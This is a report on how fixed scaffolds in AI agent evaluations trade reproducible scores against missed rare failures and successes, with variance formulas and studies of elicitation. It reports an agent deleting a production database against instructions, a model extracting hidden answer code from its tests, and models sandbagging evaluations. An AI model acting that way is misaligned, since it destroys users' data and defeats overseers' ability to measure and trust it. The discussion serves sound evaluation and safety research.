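# Fixed scaffolding in agent evaluations: reproducible scores and missed rare failures

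## What an agent evaluation holds fixed and which rare outcomes matter

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by using tools. It may search files, query a database, run code or operate a web browser, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so an agent also needs software around the model, called a scaffold or harness. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, count prompts, tools and control logic as its parts. The control logic manages the context (the text available to the model at a given moment) and ends the work when a limit or a stopping rule applies.

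Anyone who tests an agent therefore tests a model together with one particular scaffold, or a model-scaffold system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise defines evaluating "an agent" as evaluating the harness and model working together. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, lists scaffolding design, agent reliability and the configuration of the sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent runs) among the methodological problems that agent evaluations add to ordinary model tests.

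Many evaluators fix the scaffold, using the same one for every run and every model. This makes scores easier to reproduce and compare, but it may also hide rare outcomes. Missing these outcomes matters most in dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as a complex cyberattack.

### From a customer's request to a score

The scaffold is visible in a harmless task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates a shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. A second language model plays the customer and follows an instruction that the agent cannot see. In this task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money and wants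 to know both amounts.

The run starts with Mei's request. The scaffold passes it to the model, along with the shop's written policy and a list of tools for reading and changing the database. The model answers with a message to Mei or a tool call. If it is a tool call, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The policy allows only one return or exchange on a delivered order, so the agent has to look up the items, work out both savings, report them, get Mei's confirmation and then enter the return of the bottle. When the simulated customer sends a stop signal, a program compares the database with the single correct end state and checks that the agent's messages contained both amounts. The score is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

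Seven parts of this procedure affect the result.

| Part | In the retail task | A change that could alter the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that writes each message and tool request | A newer version of the model |
| Scaffold | The loop that supplies policy and tools, executes requests and returns results | A rule that blocks database changes until the customer confirms |
| Structural hints | None beyond the general policy | A note telling the agent to compare the two savings first |
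| Task | Mei's request and its one correct outcome | A vaguer request with several acceptable outcomes |
| Environment | The database, its tools and the simulated customer | A tool that times out |
| Scorer | The check of the database and of the two amounts | An added check for Mei's confirmation |
| Chance | Random sampling of words by both language models | A second run of the same task |

A structural hint is advance information about how a task is organized, such as its subtasks, where to look or the order of steps. Hints are easy to overlook because they are often part of the scaffold. For example, one scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues ran contains prompts written specifically for reproducing the results of scientific papers, which is the skill its benchmark measures. According to *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), heavy scaffolding changes what a task tests, from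 whether the agent can discover a method to whether it can execute and adapt one it was given.

The scorer can also misjudge a run. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could enter Mei's return without asking her first. That breaks the shop's policy, but the database ends up in the correct state, so the run can still score 1. Conversely, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the successor benchmark because it found a policy loophole that served the customer better than the expected answer.

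The remaining source of variation is chance. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first prompt to final result. Yao and colleagues kept the customer's instruction and the database's behaviour the same in every run, and the random choice of words still changed outcomes. A success rate, the share of runs or tasks in which the agent meets the scoring criterion, therefore needs more than one run per task to describe how the system usually performs.

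### Reasons for keeping the scaffold unchanged

The first reason to fix the scaffolding is repeatability. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, runs all 14 of its models under identical code, with no prompt, wrapper or retry rule written for a particular model. It avoids testing inside commercial products such as Claude Code or Codex CLI because these change between releases, and nobody can reproduce a score once the product has changed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guideline in January 2026, treats reproducibility as a goal alongside validity and transparency. In separate advice on cheating by agents, NIST recommends standard rules for what agents may use in a given benchmark, partly to make results more comparable.

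Models were difficult to compare before such efforts. Kapoor and colleagues looked at earlier results for nine benchmarks and a dozen model configurations, and found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold. When scaffolds differ, a gap between two models may come from the tools or the retry rules. A common scaffold leaves fewer possible causes. If one model completes Mei's task in 60% of runs and another in 80%, with the same tools, prompts and stopping rules, the gap may come from the models, from chance, or from a scaffold that suits one model better than the other.

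A fixed scaffold could favour one developer's models, which is a real worry. *Claw-Eval* responds that no model family leads on every metric and that its tool format rejects only 3.3% of calls across all models, with several competitors showing lower rejection rates than the Claude models. This is fair evidence that the tool format does not favour one developer. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the scaffold, since a model can send well-formed requests and still work badly under a given way of managing context.

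Other parts of an evaluation can change even when the scaffold is fixed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change the model behind a name without notice. An error in a fixed scaffold also recurs in every run. The same team had to discard a scaffold for customer-service tasks because of a data leak, which they discovered only after paying for the runs. The results were invalid, though they may have been repeatable.

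Some evaluators compare whole systems instead of holding the scaffold fixed. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), in which agents build climate models, pairs each language model with a scaffold. Systems that run on a subscription use medium reasoning effort, and the rest use their provider's default. The paper attributes differences between systems to the combination of language model and scaffold. Each system ran once, so the paper compares only the climate models those runs produced and makes no claim about average performance.

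### Claims about models and claims about systems

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, write a score as S(m, c, j), where m is the model, c the scaffold and j the scorer. A leaderboard reports this score for one choice of c and j, but readers treat it as a property of m. They argue that this reading requires at least that the scaffold leave to the model every decision the benchmark claims to measure. If the scaffold makes one of those decisions, the evaluator can either leave it to the model instead or relabel the score as a result about the system.

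How much this matters in practice depends on the benchmark. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), Hardy, Azam and colleagues analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks with a coefficient that goes from 0 to 1:

Eρ² = σ²ₒ / (σ²ₒ + σ²_δ)

Here σ²ₒ is the variance from lasting differences between the things ranked, and σ²_δ is the variance from conditions that can disturb the ranking. A good fit between a model and a scaffold counts towards σ²ₒ when the evaluator ranks systems, and towards σ²_δ when the evaluator ranks models. The coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for systems and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. The same leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which system to buy but a poor guide to which model is stronger.

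The meaning of a clean test result depends on the same distinction. Suppose the shop's scaffold blocks every change to the database until the customer has typed "yes", and the model would otherwise enter a return without being asked in one run out of fifty. The test will record no such returns. If the shop deploys the model with this scaffold, the guard prevents the failure, provided that it also works on inputs the test did not include. If the shop later rewrites the scaffold, or another company uses the model with its own software, the tendency that the test hid can reappear.

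Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can rarely safely assume that a model will keep the scaffold it was tested with. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, gives several reasons in its guidelines on elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model through prompts, tools, scaffolds or training. Someone could steal a model and modify it, and the users of a widely deployed model will try many different approaches. A developer could also have adjusted a model to fail the specific test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that weak elicitation can lead evaluators to underestimate what skilled or malicious users might achieve, and cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

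This puts elicitation at odds with fixed scaffolding, because comparing models calls for one scaffold for all of them, while finding the upper limit of a model's ability calls for the best scaffold for that model. METR recommends the highest-performing version available. It also asks evaluators to repair "spurious" failures, such as a scaffold that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, or to count the affected runs as successes, but to leave failures that have no obvious fix. METR called these recommendations informed guesses that it had not yet tested. But they address a real gap. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by staff of the UK institute, notes that a pass rate alone does not show whether further engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

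According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice requires its signatories to match their elicitation to both the capabilities of potential misusers and the expected use of the model. A single scaffold might not meet both requirements.

### Tail failures and rare successes

A tail failure is a serious failure that occurs in a small share of runs. The system can fail badly at a task it usually does well, or do something harmful while reaching an otherwise good result. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that used the wrong credit card to book flights. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this.

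Averages can hide rare, severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity and subtracting the result from 1. Severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of runs therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of runs. Partly for this reason, they keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any deterioration in safety as a separate constraint.

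A rare success is the completion of a dangerous task in a small share of runs. An agent that succeeds once in twenty attempts would do badly in an ordinary product test, but the same rate can be alarming in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because an attacker may be able to try again and needs only one success. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A one-in-twenty success rate at breaking into a server could meet that description if the attacker can easily retry. The same rate is less likely to meet it on a task where each attempt alerts the defenders or uses up scarce laboratory material.

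Dangerous-capability evaluators have to look for both rare successes and rare failures. If they miss a rare success, they may conclude that a capability is absent when it is only unreliable. Missing a rare failure may lead them to overlook harm that nobody requested or overestimate how dependable an attack would be. An occasional high score is also hard to interpret. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on the same task, and treats this spread as a warning sign because it may come from a crash, an ambiguous instruction or a lucky guess. It may also come from an ability that the agent shows only occasionally with that scaffold.

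Two measures separate the attacker's interest from the customer's. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and

pass^k = p^k

is the probability that all of them do. Programmers already used the first for code, where tests can pick out the one good solution. Yao and colleagues introduced the second for work such as customer service, which has to go right every time.

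A system with p = 0.9 looks dependable in a single run, but its chance of completing eight runs in a row is 0.9^8, or about 0.43, so more often than not it will fail at least once in eight. For a dangerous task with p = 0.05, an attacker's chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40, and in a hundred attempts it is over 0.99. An evaluator who stops after ten runs has about a 0.60 chance of seeing no successes.

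Because p is unknown in practice, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from n runs with c successes as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. They estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), and average both estimates over tasks. The estimates vary widely when there are few runs. If the true pass^8 is 0.43, nine and ten successes in ten runs are both common results, but nine gives an estimate of 0.2 and ten gives 1.

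The average over tasks can also mislead. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight of eight runs, was about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have completed some tasks almost every time, while others accounted for most of the failures, and the overall success rate does not show which tasks were which.

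In all these formulas, p is specific to a model in one particular scaffold. More runs in that scaffold improve the estimate of this p but don't show what it would be in another scaffold. A scaffold could also block the one sequence of actions that leads to a severe outcome without changing how much ordinary results vary. We therefore need separate evidence on whether fixing the scaffold reduces the variation in results and whether it reduces the chance that an evaluator sees a tail event.

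## Theory: what tests under one scaffold can show

Before running an agent, an evaluator can use probability theory to work out which variation disappears when the scaffold stays fixed, and how many runs it takes to see an event of a given rate. The rates themselves, and how much they differ between scaffolds, have to be measured in experiments.

### Variation within and between scaffolds

The main tool is the law of total variance, which splits the variation in a quantity into variation within groups and variation between group averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies it to the questions in a test. Part of the uncertainty in a model's score comes from the choice of questions, and the rest comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these parts data noise and prediction noise.

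The same split works for scaffolds. Let S be the score of one run through a fixed set of tasks, and let c be a scaffold drawn at random from some collection. Then

Var(S) = E[Var(S | c)] + Var(E[S | c])

The total variance of the score S is the average run-to-run variance within a scaffold plus the variance between the scaffolds' mean scores. An evaluator who fixes one scaffold, c₀, observes only the run-to-run variance within it, Var(S | c₀). Differences between scaffolds no longer contribute to the measured variance, although they are as large as before.

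Fixing the scaffold reduces a score's variance on average over the possible choices of scaffold, but a particular choice can increase it. Suppose an agent completes a task in half of its runs with scaffold A and never with scaffold B. If the evaluator picks one of the two at random for each run, the agent succeeds with probability 0.25, and the variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Fixing A raises the variance to 0.25 and fixing B lowers it to 0, for an average of 0.125.

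Extra runs on one scaffold reduce the variation between runs but not the variation between scaffolds. If σ² is the variance of a single run within a scaffold and τ² is the variance between scaffolds, then R runs on one scaffold estimate the average score over many possible scaffolds with variance τ² + σ²/R. Spreading the same R runs evenly over m randomly drawn scaffolds reduces this to τ²/m + σ²/R. If σ and τ are both 5 percentage points, ten runs on one scaffold give a standard deviation of 5.2 points, while two runs on each of five scaffolds give 2.7. Generalizability theory extends this calculation to several sources of variation at once. Miller's version applies to questions and shows the same limit. In one example, answering each question repeatedly can remove at most two-thirds of the variance, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

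### Why a steady score reveals little about ability

Within one scaffold, the variance of a score depends on how the chances of success are spread over the tasks. Let X_i be 1 if the agent completes task i and 0 if it doesn't, with success probability p_i. Since X_i² equals X_i, the variance of X_i is p_i − p_i², or p_i(1 − p_i). The score is the sum of the X_i divided by the number of tasks, N. If the outcomes are independent, their variances add up, and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N²:

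Var(score) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / N²

If an agent completes each of 100 tasks half the time, the variance of its score is 100 × 0.25 / 10,000 = 0.0025, which gives a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If it instead always completes 50 of the tasks and never completes the other 50, the mean score is still 50%, but every term in the variance is 0, so the score is exactly 50% in every run.

Rearranging the formula shows why. If p̄ is the mean of the p_i and v is their variance across tasks, then

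Var(score) = [p̄(1 − p̄) − v] / N

For a given mean, the score varies least between runs when success rates differ most between tasks. A score of 50% on every run could come from a model that reliably solves half the tasks and fails the rest. It could also come from a scaffold that makes the decisive choice in every task and gets half of them wrong. In that case, the model might do much better if it made the choice itself.

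A steady score may also fail to carry over to other tasks. Wang gives the example of a model that answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and never changes an answer. Rerunning the test gives the same score each time, but scores on new sets of 100 questions of the same kind would vary with a standard deviation of 5 points.

Miller describes how evaluators can produce this kind of steadiness by accident. A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it picks its words. Suppose that at the usual setting, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always gives the likelier answer, so every chance below one half becomes 0 and every chance above one half becomes 1. Repeated answers to the same question no longer vary, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per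 question, the total variance is 1/4 at both settings. If the chances instead lie between 1/3 and 1, the mean score also rises from 2/3 to 3/4. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance. A scaffold that takes decisions away from the model could have a similar effect, pushing success rates towards 0 on some tasks and towards 1 on others.

Rare events barely affect the run-to-run variance of a score. Suppose an agent completes each of 99 ordinary tasks half the time and can never complete a hundredth task, which is dangerous. The standard deviation of its score is 4.975 points. If the chance of completing the dangerous task rises from 0 to 2%, the standard deviation becomes 4.977 points. No evaluator would notice the difference, so evaluators can't use run-to-run variance to detect rare events.

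Evaluators can estimate the variance more precisely from the results for each task than from total scores. Wang simulated five runs of 100 tasks with a success rate of one half, and found that the estimate from the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the separate task results. The task-level estimate requires that outcomes on different tasks are independent, so a server outage that spoils many tasks in the same run would invalidate it. NIST has applied a fuller statistical model, which estimates the difficulty of each item along with the components of variance, to results from 22 language models and three benchmarks.

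### How many runs it takes to see a rare event

If an event has probability p in each run, an evaluator has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs, which is the same formula as pass@k.

Evaluators usually face the reverse problem, because they have a record without any events and want to know which rates it excludes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

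p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula to certify the behaviour of simulated agents, and calculates that about 45 test episodes without a failure show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. For more than about 30 runs without a failure, 3/n is a good approximation to the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 2% event | Chance of seeing a 1% event | Chance of seeing a 0.1% event | 95% upper bound if no event appears |
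|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 1% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 5% | 5.8% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% | 14% | 2.0% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 95% | 26% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.1% |

An event that happens in a quarter of all runs may not appear in a sample of ten. Three hundred runs without the event rule out rates above about 1%, and each further tenfold reduction in that bound takes ten times as many runs.

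In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this arithmetic to tests in which evaluators send a model harmful requests. If the model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench set, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. This is substantial evidence of safety for common harms but very weak evidence for rare ones. Kaur shows this by comparing a model that does harm in 0.1% of cases with one that does so in 0.05%. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the more harmful model by 0.77, so the odds change little.

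In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a treatment does not cause a suspected effect because no events were detected, and recommends the 3/n bound. It also tells reviewers to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thorough the detection methods were. In an agent evaluation, the number of runs corresponds only to the number of patients, and the thoroughness of detection depends partly on the scaffold.

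### Three hundred runs on one scaffold or two

Suppose a harmful act never happens with scaffold A and happens in 2% of runs with scaffold B. An evaluator can do at most 300 runs and doesn't know which scaffold is riskier.

Suppose a model performs some act in 2% of runs under scaffold B and never under scaffold A, and a tester has 300 runs. If she picks one scaffold at random and uses it throughout, she has a 50% chance of picking A and seeing nothing. If she picks B, she sees the act with probability 1 − 0.98^300, or 99.8%, so her overall chance of seeing it is about 50%. If she gives each scaffold 150 runs instead, that chance rises to 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%.

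Both plans produce three harmful acts on average. If the evaluator uses a single scaffold, she expects six with the risky one and none with the other, whereas splitting the runs between the two gives about three whichever one is risky.

The general formula shows when splitting helps. Let the event rates be a and b, and write u = (1 − a)^(n/2) and w = (1 − b)^(n/2). A randomly chosen single scaffold misses the event with probability (u² + w²)/2, and the split plan misses it with probability uw. The difference is

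(u² + w²)/2 − uw = (u − w)²/2

This gain is never negative, so splitting the runs between the two scaffolds never lowers the chance of detection compared with choosing one scaffold at random. When the rates are equal, u equals w and the gain is zero. For example, if the rate is 1% on both scaffolds, 300 runs detect the event with probability 95% under either plan. The gain is also tiny if both rates are so high that either plan would find the event, or so low that 300 runs would probably miss it.

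Splitting the runs is worse than choosing the right scaffold. An evaluator who knew that B was the riskier scaffold could put all 300 runs there and raise her chance of finding the event from 95% to 99.8%. Splitting also becomes less effective as the number of scaffolds grows. If only one scaffold in ten has the 2% rate, an evaluator who puts all 300 runs on one scaffold chosen at random finds the event about 10% of the time, and one who puts 30 runs on each finds it about 45% of the time.

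If the split plan produces no events in 150 runs on each scaffold, the upper bound on the average of the two rates is still about 1%, but the bound for either scaffold alone is 2%. Neither plan bounds the rate on a third scaffold.

### When runs are not independent

All these figures assume that runs are independent once the model, scaffold and task are fixed. The assumption fails if runs share a cause that the evaluator has overlooked, or if agents in different runs can influence one another. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which a hidden variable gives every attempt in a campaign the same outcome, success with probability r and failure otherwise. If r is 2%, an evaluator who does 300 runs in such a campaign has a 2% chance of seeing a success, whereas the formula for independent runs gives 99.8%.

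For milder dependence, Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics as an approximation. If observations come in groups of m and the correlation within a group is ρ, the evaluator divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 runs count as about 88 independent ones. On this view, an expert who adapts a hundred prompts to the model's answers has carried out one trial, because each prompt depends on the last.

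If the question is about scaffolds in general, the scaffold is a shared cause of the results of every run on it. In the example with rates of 0% and 2%, the correlation between two runs on the same randomly chosen scaffold is only about 0.01. But over 300 runs, this correlation multiplies the variance of the measured rate by 1 + 299 × 0.01, or about 4, so 300 runs on one scaffold are worth roughly 75 independent runs. At the average rate of 1%, 75 independent runs would detect the event 53% of the time, close to the exact figure of 50% for 300 runs on one scaffold.

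### From single runs to a campaign of attempts

Even a valid bound for single runs can mislead if an attacker can try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study dangerous tasks with steps in a fixed order. The evaluator starts the agent from a prepared state before each step and records whether it passes. If every attempt fails, how to interpret this result depends on what an attacker loses when an attempt fails.

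In a four-step task with ten failed tests at each step, an attacker could make 169 attempts before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning. If the agent keeps every step it has passed, the number drops to 10. Both figures are at 97.5% confidence and count each try at one step as an attempt.

A success rate of about 8.8% on every step accounts for both figures. At that rate, forty failures in a row have a probability of 2.5%, so the record does not rule that rate out. An agent that starts over after every failure needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of about 0.088⁴, or 6 in 100,000. Such a streak could begin at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the chance of seeing one is at most about 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, and its chance of getting them exceeds 1% after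 eleven attempts.

Whether progress survives a failure can depend on the scaffold, for instance on whether it saves files and notes between attempts. The result also requires that the chance of passing a step in deployment never exceeds the chance measured in the test, regardless of what has happened before or what state the scaffold is in. The paper calls this the transport assumption and states that the test does not check it. The assumption would fail if an attacker used a better scaffold.

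### From "not observed" to "not capable"

The bounds so far apply to a model in a known scaffold. To claim that the model itself lacks a dangerous capability, a developer needs a further argument, and there is dispute over whether any such argument can succeed.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure may be due to the prompts, tools or training that the evaluators used, and nobody has a principled method for telling whether these were the best possible. Their example is CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project,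 it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts.

Establishing a lower bound on capability also requires checking how the agent succeeded, since an apparent success may not be a real one. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited flaws in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task can influence how often this happens.

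Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more optimistic because it asks a narrower question. Its post *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats a capability evaluation as a way to set an upper limit on what particular models will do in a particular deployment, and elicitation as the procedure that makes the limit credible. The post distinguishes two kinds of elicitation, one for danger that comes from people and one for danger that comes from the model itself.

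Human-bounding elicitation estimates an upper limit on what people could achieve by prompting, modifying or building a scaffold for the model. The developer asks a red team, a group that plays the attackers, to do better than the real attackers would. In the post's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for terrorists acting alone. The team has more people and probably more skill, and it can read the same published research on scaffolds, so if it fails, a lone attacker will probably fail too.

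This argument depends on two checkable conditions. The deployment must stay roughly the same, or the developer must repeat the evaluation as scaffolds improve. The model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, must also stay secure, because a developer cannot recall a stolen or published model when a better scaffold appears. The post concedes that no red team can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community.

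Barnett and Thiergart agree that evaluators can in principle assess misuse if they are better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities, for example because they can train the model on the dangerous task or use a version without safety training. They doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, especially against states with large resources, so the disagreement between the two papers on misuse is more about how good the evaluators are than about logic.

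The gap is wider for generalization-bounding elicitation, which puts an upper limit on what the model itself might do if situations in deployment bring out behaviour that the test did not. For instance, a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. One method is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to follow every request, and argue that this training has removed any habits that would lower its performance. Another is to train the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. If sandbagging lowers its reward, training should tend to remove the habit.

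Redwood Research lists several ways this could fail. A developer with ten dangerous tasks might train on five and test on the other five, while the model sandbags on only one of the test tasks, such as colluding with other AI systems. Human demonstrations may also teach a model worse strategies than it would find by itself. In one set of research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts, so imitating people could have made them perform worse. Rare sandbagging is particularly hard to remove because it has little effect on the training signal, but it could change the conclusion if success on any one of many tasks would be dangerous.

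Developers can test whether their elicitation methods recover an ability that a model has been deliberately trained to hide. This evidence is useful but limited, because it can only show that the methods recover abilities the testers already knew about. Barnett and Thiergart think behavioural evaluations cannot solve this problem, because a misaligned system may be better at using its own abilities than evaluators are at eliciting them. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

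### How much a stronger scaffold is worth

Kaur offers a way to quantify the disagreement. Let q₁ be the chance that a test draws out the harmful behaviour if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance if its risk is acceptable. After n independent trials without the behaviour, the odds that the model is dangerous change by the factor

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

Let q₁ be the probability that a test succeeds against a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one clean trial divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If both are 0.9, a clean trial leaves the odds unchanged, because both kinds of model are equally likely to produce one.

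As a rough illustration based on the Naptime figures, suppose a dangerous model would exploit 5% of vulnerabilities with the old scaffold and 71% with the new one, and a harmless model would exploit none. To lower the estimated odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of 20, an evaluator would need 59 clean trials with the old scaffold but only 3 with the new one. This treats the vulnerabilities as independent trials of equal difficulty, which they surely were not. But it shows how a better scaffold can strengthen the evidence from a clean result more than many extra runs can.

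To estimate q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model that they know has the capability. If that model also fails to show the capability with the chosen scaffold, a clean record for the new model is very weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such reference models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the capability in them. If the new model recognises the test and behaves differently, the reference model's results make the test look more sensitive than it is.

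Strong elicitation can therefore support a bound on what a named group of attackers could do with a secured model over a limited period, but not yet a bound on everything the model could do. A clean record from a single scaffold, with no positive control, supports neither bound. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that omits the elicitation method as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

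### From METR's 2024 guidelines to practice in 2026

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines were an early attempt to turn these concerns into a procedure. Evaluators would improve the agent on practice tasks and then run it on separate test tasks. Besides spurious and real failures, METR recognised "tradeoffs", where a fix for one kind of task could harm performance on another. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of its text budget. Evaluators would then declare that they knew of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and that their safety margin for future improvements was large enough. METR suggested that a second team could later test the first claim by trying to beat the result. Such a check would have been valuable because it could have shown that the claim was wrong.

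The best-practice document that NAAIMES published in July 2026 makes elicitation experiments a routine part of protocol design, alongside steps for writing, running and debugging the evaluation. It covers only automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers.

METR now asks for much more than a score on test tasks. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* advises assessors to analyse a developer's internal incidents and consider whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. It also advises them to examine whether the developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the organisation is also exploring tests of whether systems would take catastrophic actions in practice, rather than whether they could. Results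 from a fixed scaffold that draws out the highest performance may therefore be a poor guide to how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary use.

Developers have been slower to justify in their policies how strong their elicitation is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% on whether it had shown that its elicitation methods match the efforts of potential attackers. The developer had promised to work on intensive elicitation and acknowledged that others might put in significantly more effort than its evaluators, but it had not explained why its evaluations were thorough enough.

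## Repeated runs with the scaffold unchanged

Once an evaluator fixes the scaffold, the remaining variation comes from the model's random sampling and the environment. Several teams have measured this variation by running the same agent on the same tasks many times.

### Sixty thousand attempts at 500 problems

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. The agent reads a description of a bug or missing feature and edits the code, and it passes if automated tests then succeed.

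The team tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds. They wrote the first, nano-agent, themselves and kept it minimal to be sure that no model had trained with it. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it in training. The team tested each model and scaffold pair at the developers' recommended temperature and again at temperature 0. They ran 500 tasks ten times in each of these 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs.

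The table gives the mean score and the standard deviation (SD) over ten runs. It also gives the SD that would result if every task had the same chance of success.

| Model, temperature | nano-agent: mean | SD | SD if tasks were equal | R2E-Gym: mean | SD | SD if tasks were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | 16.4% | 0.7 | 1.7 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0 | 16.4% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
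| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 34.4% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 19.2% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 2.2 | 34.9% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Devstral-2, 0 | 63.8% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 35.4% | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, for example, scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. Random variation would produce spreads of about this size, since the range of ten draws from a normal distribution averages roughly three standard deviations. If a developer runs each of two versions once and reports a gain of 2 or 3 points, the gain may therefore be due only to chance. The difference between scaffolds for Devstral-2 is much larger, at almost 29 points.

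Temperature 0 did not make the runs repeatable. In theory the model then always picks the most likely next word, but computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests they process at the same time. The standard deviation rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in none, though with ten runs per configuration, none of these rises is convincing on its own. DeepSWE-preview also scored lower at temperature 0, by 11 points on nano-agent and 15 on R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2's scores hardly changed.

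### How identical runs come apart

Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two runs of the same task diverged almost immediately. They measured this in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it came at token 9 and token 32, respectively.

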